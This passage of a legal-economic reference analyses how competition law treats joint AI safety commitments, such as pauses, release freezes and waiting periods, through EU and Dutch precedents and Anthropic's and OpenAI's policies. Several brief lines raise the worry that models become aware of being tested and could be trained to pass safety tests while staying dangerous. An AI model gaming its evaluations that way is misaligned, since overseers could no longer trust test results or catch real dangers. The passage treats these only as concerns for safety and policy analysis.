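The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) concerned CECED, the European association of household appliance makers. Washing machines in Europe carried an energy label with grades from A, the most efficient, to G. Manufacturers with more than 95 percent of the market agreed to stop making and importing machines in grades D to G, with a few exceptions. They would drop grades E to G after 1997 and grade D after 1999.

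The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object. Some manufacturers already concentrated on efficient machines, and the agreement assured them that rivals would no longer undercut them with cheaper, less efficient ones. It would eliminate 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995. Most of these sold slowly, since machines in grades D to G made up only 10 or 11 percent of sales in 1997. The Commission noted that the agreement did not directly reduce output, because manufacturers would in principle replace each discontinued machine with a more efficient one.

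Upgrading a machine to grade C added between €6.30 and €60 to the cost of making it. The buyer would recover the extra expense through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on electricity prices and how often the household did laundry. The average machine lasted 12 years, so the total savings would be 3.6 to 16 times the extra cost, without discounting future savings.

The Commission then counted the benefits to everyone else. It valued each metric ton of carbon dioxide avoided at €41 to €61 and put much higher values on avoided sulfur dioxide and nitrous oxide. It estimated that, on reasonable assumptions, the benefits to society would be more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It added that this would give consumers a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers saved nothing.

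It also considered whether the manufacturers could have achieved the same result with less restriction. They could have agreed only on an average efficiency for the industry, but large retailers might then have kept ordering the cheap, inefficient machines. They could have relied on information campaigns, but the label already told buyers how much electricity a machine used, and buyers did not take into account the cost of pollution to other people. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a published safety score, because customers who know that a model could help a terrorist may still buy it if it writes good software.

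The Commission exempted the agreement until the end of 2001. According to European Sources Online, it later closed its examination of similar agreements on dishwashers and water heaters after concluding that their benefits outweighed the restrictions.

### Five coal plants

In 2013 four Dutch electricity producers planned to close five coal-fired power plants from the 1980s, three in 2016 and two in 2017. The plan was part of a national Energy Agreement among employers, unions, environmental groups and the government. The industry association asked the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) whether the closures were compatible with competition law. ACM answered informally, in its *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*, that they probably were not.

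The plants had about 10 percent of the generating capacity in the Netherlands. Without them, suppliers would more often have to use plants that cost more to run. A model of the Dutch market predicted that the wholesale price would rise by an average of 0.9 percent between 2016 and 2021, which would cost electricity users €75 million a year. The producers pointed out that the country had too much capacity and that they were earning poor returns. ACM replied that the model already accounted for the excess capacity and still predicted higher prices.

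To value the cleaner air, ACM multiplied each reduction by a standard price:

| Pollutant | Reduction per year | Value per kilogram | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

ACM rounded the total to €30 million, which left users €45 million a year worse off. It gave almost no weight to the 4.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide the plants would no longer emit. Under the EU's emissions trading system, companies need an allowance for each ton they emit, and the total number of allowances is fixed. Other companies could buy the allowances the closed plants no longer needed and emit the carbon dioxide themselves.

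The producers also said they would invest in offshore wind farms only if the closures went ahead. ACM refused to count those investments because they did not follow directly from the closures. Developers who promised to spend the savings from a compute cap on safety research might get the same answer, unless the agreement itself required the spending.

### Whether the form or the arithmetic decided

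On paper, both authorities decided by comparing benefits with costs, and carbon dioxide accounted for most of the difference between the two outcomes. The Commission could instead have condemned the washing machine agreement as a restriction by object, and ACM could have rejected the closures simply because they removed capacity.

If ACM had used the Commission's lowest value of €41 a ton, the avoided carbon dioxide would have been worth about €193 million a year, and the total benefits would have been roughly three times the cost. The benefits would have equaled the cost at just €9.60 a ton. If the Commission had ignored carbon dioxide, its estimate of the benefits to society would have fallen by about 60 percent, judging by the emissions figures in its decision. Those benefits would still have been nearly three times the added cost, and buyers would also have saved on electricity.

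The form of each agreement still affected the result of the calculation. When manufacturers drop an inefficient washing machine, they offer customers a better one, and customers get some of the benefit each time they do laundry, whereas producers who close a power plant offer their customers nothing in its place. A standard is therefore likely to do better than a closure in this kind of calculation, because it usually leaves buyers with a product that is better in at least one respect.

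The authorities also disagreed about whose benefits count. Henk Don, a member of ACM's board, replied to its critics in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*. He wrote that ACM could count only benefits to the buyers who would pay more for electricity, and that those benefits had to compensate them. Otherwise, he argued, producers could decide for themselves what the public interest was and make their customers pay for it. He saw weighing buyers' losses against other people's gains as a political choice for the government. Stevens had given Congress much the same role in the engineers' case. The Dutch government later used its own powers to set efficiency requirements for coal plants, and all five had closed by the middle of 2017.

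This disagreement matters more for AI than for washing machines. A safety standard that mainly protects outsiders could qualify for an exemption under the Commission's reasoning in CECED but would fail Don's test.

AI developers would also find it much harder to quantify the benefit of their agreement. ACM could look up the price of a kilogram of sulfur dioxide, but nobody has a comparable figure for the risk from an unreleased AI model. Suppose a release freeze costs European customers €75 million and might prevent an accident that would do €100 billion of damage. If the freeze lowers the probability of that accident by 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit is €100 million. If the reduction is only 0.02 points, the benefit is €20 million, which is less than the freeze costs. Experts could easily disagree by that much or more. ACM said it could not resolve such uncertainty in the companies'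 favor, because Article 101(3) requires them to prove their case.

### The 2023 European guidelines

The Commission's revised 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements, which covers objectives such as reducing pollution, respecting human rights and improving animal welfare. AI safety is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, so developers could argue that their safety standards deserve similar treatment.

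The guidelines describe a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. The Commission considers a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

1. The process is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
2. Companies that do not want to join are under no obligation to comply.
3. Participants remain free to go beyond the standard.
4. They exchange only the sensitive commercial information that the standard requires.
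5. Companies outside the process have effective, non-discriminatory access to the result.
6. The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the participants have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

Developers could write the testing rule to meet the first five conditions. The largest developers together would probably have more than 20 percent of the market, so they would have to show that the tests did not make their models much more expensive or much worse. Even if they could not show this, the standard would not automatically be illegal. The Commission would examine its effects and, if necessary, apply Article 101(3).

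A release freeze could not use this route, because it sets no standard for a model to meet and does not let a participant go further by being more careful. The guidelines also warn companies not to use sustainability to disguise limits on output. But they allow competitors to agree to phase out harmful products, such as coal, and an agreement to withdraw models that fail a test might fit that description.

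The guidelines let companies count benefits to outsiders, which they call collective benefits, under Article 101(3) only if the customers who bear the cost substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or belong to that group. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel meet this condition because they also breathe the cleaner air, but European shoppers who pay more for cotton grown with fewer chemicals do not, because they don't live near the farms. The companies must also show how much of the benefit goes to their own customers, and that share must be large enough to make up for the customers' loss.

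Suppose a safeguard costs European AI users €500 million a year and saves the EU's roughly 450 million residents €2 billion in expected losses from cyberattacks, spread evenly among them. If 100 million residents use the models, their share of the benefit is about €444 million. That is less than they pay, so the agreement fails this part of the test, even though the total benefit is four times the cost. With 150 million users, their share would be about €667 million, and the agreement would pass. Developers would therefore find it easier to defend a safeguard against attacks that could hit almost anyone in Europe than one that protects a distant country where few of their customers live.

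## Where if-then commitments fall

An if-then commitment can require a developer to install a safeguard or to stop work, so a court could not classify one by its form alone. It would have to look at five parts of the commitment.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whose model starts the duty, and when | An evaluator tests the developer's own model during training. |
| Threshold | How capable the model must be | The model breaks into half of a set of test networks unaided. |
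| Measure | What the developer must then do | It stops training the model. |
| Release condition | What frees the developer from the duty | Outside experts spend two weeks trying to misuse the model and fail. |
| Judge | Who decides whether the model has reached the threshold and met the condition | The evaluator |

It is hard to settle on a threshold and on who should judge whether it has been met. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Doubling the pace is a large change because gains multiply. If computing power and algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain per year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, the yearly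 gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data this autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This does not settle whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, because the company looks at overall capability and compares the current pace with the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has activated part of the policy. Careful analysts could disagree about the same data, and the policy lets Anthropic decide whether the threshold has been met.

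### From company policies to competitors' promises

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, promising to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company adopted its policy alone and could change it without asking a competitor.

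The companies have used that freedom to revise their commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares if-then commitments to an early version of a product that a company releases to find its faults. He expects them to be vague and thinly justified at first, and suggests that critics watch how often companies revise them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. If four rivals had adopted a single policy, they would have had to negotiate what each could build every time they revised it.

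The closest thing to a joint commitment is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A plaintiff could easily prove that the companies had agreed to something, but would have trouble showing that the agreement restrained competition, because each company was to choose its own thresholds.

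These policies have sometimes led developers to add safeguards rather than stop. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It released the model anyway, with the stricter protections its policy required. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

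Anthropic dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it believed it had no lead. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

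Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also makes "competitor-contingent commitments" to follow those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

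Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has abandoned its experiment in self-restraint and now offers only statements of intent. The old pledge was safer under antitrust law because, by Anthropic's own account, it applied whether or not other developers did the same. A company may lawfully react to what its rivals visibly do, as an airline does when it matches a fare. But a public promise to slow down if others do looks somewhat like an offer, and a company needs information about its rivals' work to be confident that they are complying. A plaintiff would have a much better case than one built on the statement "Dario is right" if several developers published matching conditional pledges and then arranged to verify them.

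### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out what a joint commitment would involve in *Coordinated Pausing*. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models it has already released and publishes no related research.
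3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates the failure, tries to make the model safer and adds controls. The others take similar precautions where appropriate.
5. Developers resume only after reaching a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

The third step makes this a shared pause, and its effect on customers depends heavily on how "similar" is defined. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models by architecture, size, training data or computing power, but leave the definition to later research. A broad definition could stop most frontier work at every company. Customers could also lose access to a model they already use, which would not happen under a release freeze.

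Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, from voluntary restraint to legal duty. The last column is an assessment of each version under American law.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Low, if each really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | Highest |
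| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all of them hire | The auditor | Substantial |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Little or none for conduct the law requires |

Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results, and outsiders press them to stop if the results are alarming. If several companies paused after the same bad news, that would not prove an agreement, because each would have its own reason to worry. But voluntary pausing does little to stop a company that ignores the pressure, and Alaga and Schuett prefer all the other versions to it.

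A pausing agreement is a contract with penalties, under which the parties notify one another of failed tests and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. Felstead lists such a pause as a form of collaboration between developers, and he thinks the terms that make it work would also help a plaintiff prove the collaboration. The collective decision to resume adds another risk, because competitors would be voting on when one another's products could reach customers.

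Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers might avoid this antitrust problem if each contracted separately with a third party, though they say they are not experts in antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, could make pausing a condition of membership. This seems too optimistic, because the football universities and the engineers who refused to quote prices also acted through associations, and the Supreme Court treated the associations' rules as agreements among competitors.

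The mutual auditor, the version Alaga and Schuett find particularly promising, has a similar weakness. American courts can infer an agreement among competitors from their separate contracts with the same outsider. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer persuaded toy makers one by one to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. Each agreed on the condition that its competitors do the same, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. According to *Coordinated Pausing*, developers might accept the auditor's power only if their main competitors also took part, and a plaintiff would argue that this is the same condition the toy makers set.

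An auditor can still warn developers about a failed test without revealing a rival's training plans, and it has less reason than a competitor to prolong a pause. A court applying the rule of reason would probably count both in the developers' favor. But a promise to stop when a rival's model fails is still an agreement between the companies, even if an auditor runs the tests.

A legal duty to pause solves this problem but takes time to enact. Alaga and Schuett think it should come eventually, partly because only this version involves a democratically accountable body in the decision.

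They also warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or a trailing one might do so to catch up. They advise against retaliating against companies that do not take part, but suggest pressing cloud providers to cut off computing power during a pause. If the cutoff applied to companies that had never signed, it would look much like the gas companies' alleged refusal to supply Radiant Burners' customers.

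### Anthropic's fourteen days

Amodei (2026) wants to put several if-then commitments into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, proposes five principles for federal legislation. The first three would require developers to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The fourth is a speed limit meant to keep AI from building its own successors without people. The fifth is to pace the frontier as a whole, which, WPXI reports, includes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety and security. This is roughly the own-model pause as a legal duty, with a wider range of possible safeguards. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

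The speed limit is a waiting period. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, although it may use the model for safety work at once. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. According to Freedom Bunker, his proposal would let a qualified agency extend the legally required wait.

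Anthropic has also slowed down in two other ways. First, it postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Second, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic says the pause will last until it is better at detecting misuse.

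Anthropic decided all this alone, so Section 1 does not apply. It also judges its own compliance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when the security work is good enough. The newsletter also points out that the essay did not announce a new decision, since Anthropic had told prospective investors about the delay in an October 26 filing. That filing may help Anthropic in *Buist*, because a company preparing to sell shares has to disclose such a decision regardless of whether its rivals will learn of it.

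### If rivals agreed to wait

Suppose four developers agreed to the waiting period themselves, without waiting for Congress, and set it at 90 days. The trigger would be a capability, because the wait would start only when a developer had trained a model that advanced the frontier. But the length would be fixed, so a developer that understood its new model perfectly after a week would still have to wait the other 83 days.

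The wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because the developer could go on using its previous model for research. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays the successor by

w × (1 − 1/s) days

The work done with the old model's help during the w-day wait would have taken only w/s days with the new one. The formula assumes that building the successor takes longer than the wait.

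| How much faster research is with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The waiting period therefore delays research only slightly when a new model adds little to it, and by nearly the full wait when the model would do most of the research. This suits Amodei's purpose, since he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. For the same reason, the restraint on competition would grow as the models improved, even if the developers never changed the number of days.

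Customers could buy the new model on the first day of the wait, so the clause is less severe than a release freeze. Like a compute cap, it restricts the work that leads to a later product. In a roughly comparable case, car dealers around Detroit agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and some weekday evenings, without agreeing on how many cars to sell. The Sixth Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade, because shoppers had less opportunity to compare cars (*In re Detroit Auto Dealers Association*, 1992). The court did not treat the shorter hours as illegal per se.

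Developers would have a better justification than the dealers if they needed the time to study each model. But then they could agree to do the study instead of agreeing to wait a fixed number of days. For example, a developer could start using its new model for research once an independent evaluator had finished a published set of checks, whether that took 20 days or 120. That would be close to the testing rule. If the developers insisted on 90 days even after the evaluator had finished, a plaintiff would quote Amodei's phrase "speed limit" and argue that the purpose was to slow everyone down.

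The developers would also have to define the frontier. If it meant the best model any of them had trained, each would need to know how good the others' unreleased models were. It would be safer for each to compare a new model only with its own earlier ones, or to let an evaluator make the comparison confidentially.

### Five questions about a clause

The five questions below are this reference's own analysis, not a legal test. A "yes" makes a clause more like a conduct standard, and a "no" more like an output cap.

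1. *Does only the firm's own model trigger the duty?* If so, its rivals keep selling while it waits, and it may lose customers to them. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. A shared pause protects each company from that loss.
2. *Is the measure a safeguard instead of a stop?* A safeguard usually changes what customers get, while a stop leaves them without it.
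3. *Can a firm end the duty sooner by better safety work?* If so, the developers still compete to make their models safe first.
4. *Does someone independent set and judge the threshold?* The conduit and boiler cases show what can happen when competitors do this themselves.
5. *Does each firm keep control of its dates?* An agreed date directly removes competition over who releases first.

| Clause | Own model only? | Safeguard? | Ends sooner with better safety work? | Independent threshold and judge? | Control of dates? |
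|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | No; it applies from the start | No | No | No | Only for smaller models |
| Release freeze | No; it applies from the start | No | No | No | No |
| Testing rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, if good preparation shortens the tests | Independent judge; the clause does not say who writes the tests | Yes, apart from the evaluator's time |
| Safeguard rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, once it has safeguard Y |
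| Own-model pause | Yes | No | Yes | Not stated | Yes, until its model reaches X; then its own work decides |
| Shared pause | No | No | Not stated; probably not by its own work alone | Not stated | No |
| Waiting period | Yes | No, but sales continue | No | Not stated | For the new model, but not fully for its successor |

The table's questions come from the features that separate output caps from conduct standards, so the answers for the first four clauses are unsurprising. The table is more useful for the last three. The own-model pause is fairly close to a conduct standard, even though it requires a stop. The shared pause is closer to a release freeze. The waiting period has the same trigger as the own-model pause but a fixed length, like a freeze.

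One bad answer can matter more than four good ones, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. If the developers chose a threshold to exclude a particular newcomer, a clause that left everyone free to choose release dates would hardly help them.

A plaintiff could also object that the own-model pause is still a promise among competitors to withhold a product, and that the per se rule has no exception for products that fail a test. This is a real risk. But suppose several airlines agreed that each would ground any of its own aircraft with a cracked wing until it repaired the wing. They would fly fewer passengers that week. It is hard to imagine a court condemning the agreement without asking about its effects, because an airline with sound aircraft could fly as much as it liked and take the others' passengers. If they had agreed to ground every airline's fleet whenever one airline found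 a crack, the court would have more reason to be suspicious.

### The same ninety days

A release freeze, the testing rule and a shared pause can each impose a 90-day delay on a developer whose model is ready on March 1. For the shared pause, suppose a rival's model reached X on March 1, and the agreement lets everyone resume only when that rival has shown safeguard Y, which it does on May 30. Customers get the developer's model on the same day in all three cases, but small changes in the facts have different results in each.

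| Change in the facts | Release freeze | Testing rule | Shared pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer prepares so well that the evaluator needs only 60 days. | It still releases on May 30. | It releases on April 30. | It still releases on May 30. |
| Another company had its model ready for testing on January 1. | That company waits until May 30, if it has not already released the model. | Its 90 days of tests end on April 1. | It waits until May 30, if its model is comparable and not yet released. |
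| The rival needs another month to show safeguard Y. | Nothing changes. | Nothing changes. | Everyone waits another month. |

Under the testing rule, customers can therefore turn to the company that finished on April 1, which gives the other developers a reason to prepare better next time. The shared pause is worse than the freeze in one respect, because the slowest company can hold up all the others. Alaga and Schuett see a benefit in this, since developers who fear one another's failures have a reason to share safety research. They may well be right, but an ordinary competitor would rather overtake a struggling rival than help it.

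A narrower clause could keep part of the shared pause's benefit. If an evaluator found X in one company's model, every participant would have ten days to test its own comparable models. Any developer that also found X would stop until it had shown Y, and the rest could continue. A rival's failure would require a developer to test, but only the developer's own result could make it stop for longer. In the example, a developer whose model lacked X could release it on March 11 instead of May 30.

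How much safety this would sacrifice depends on how reliable the tests are. Alaga and Schuett would stop similar models because they expect them to have similar dangers, and a test might miss those dangers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. If he is right, the safety case for the full shared pause gets stronger, while its antitrust risk stays the same.

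### A threshold just below the next model

A skeptic could say the five questions are easy to evade. Four developers could sign an own-model pause and set X just below the level that each of their next models will reach. Each would then stop because of its own model, but they would all stop at about the same time, so the clause would have the same effect as an output cap.

A recent proposal raises this worry in practice. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Altman endorsed the idea, as Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, with lower scores meaning better predictions.

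OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-4's score of about 0.91 means that its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.70 would be equivalent to a choice among about 2. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade, and that he expects further capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

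Suppose four developers all have models at 0.76 and expect their next ones to score between 0.72 and 0.74. If they agree to stop at 0.75, all four will stop in the next generation. They could know this when they sign, because scaling laws predict this kind of score fairly well from the size of a training run. Predictions of when a model will first break into a network unaided are much less reliable. Perplexity's precision makes it attractive for verifying a promise, but would also make it convenient for a cartel.

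A perplexity limit would restrict capability more firmly than a compute cap in one way, because a developer could not use better algorithms to train a stronger predictor without crossing it. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining score. OpenAI's figures also come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, so rivals could not directly compare their own models with them. Developers would need a common test set and measurements other than perplexity.

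The skeptic is right that a court should look beyond the wording. But a threshold close to the next model's capabilities does not prove bad faith, because an honest committee would also put it there if danger begins just above today's capabilities. A plaintiff would learn more from what the developers knew about one another's next models and whether they chose the threshold before or after learning it.

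The release condition matters even more. Pachocki wants developers to wait until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" has improved enough, for example through a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. "Our" could mean each developer's ability or the whole industry's. If the first developer to build such a tool could cross the limit alone, the agreement would reward its safety work, as the safeguard rule does. If every developer had to wait until the whole industry was ready, the limit would be a shared ceiling on capability with no agreed end date. According to Exame, the essay announces no agreement, so the companies can still choose the first version.

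### A threshold nobody reaches

The opposite complaint, that a high enough threshold restrains nothing and so raises no antitrust concern, is right for most clauses. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff could not show harm from a safeguard rule that had never applied to any model, and a customer could not claim damages for a delay that never happened.

If a court would classify the shared pause as a naked restraint, the Justice Department could challenge it under *Socony-Vacuum* before any model reached the threshold. The developers would have taken on serious legal risk before their promise had made anyone safer.

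They also could not assume that models would stay below the threshold. Anthropic released a model that needed the stricter protections less than two years after its first policy.

A threshold can affect even a model that never reaches it. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers will train models to pass the tests while leaving the danger in place. A developer might also stop training early. If the threshold is a score of 60 on a test of hacking ability and a model scores 58, its developer may release it as it is instead of training it for another month. Customers would then get a weaker model than the developer could have made, even though no model had triggered the pause.
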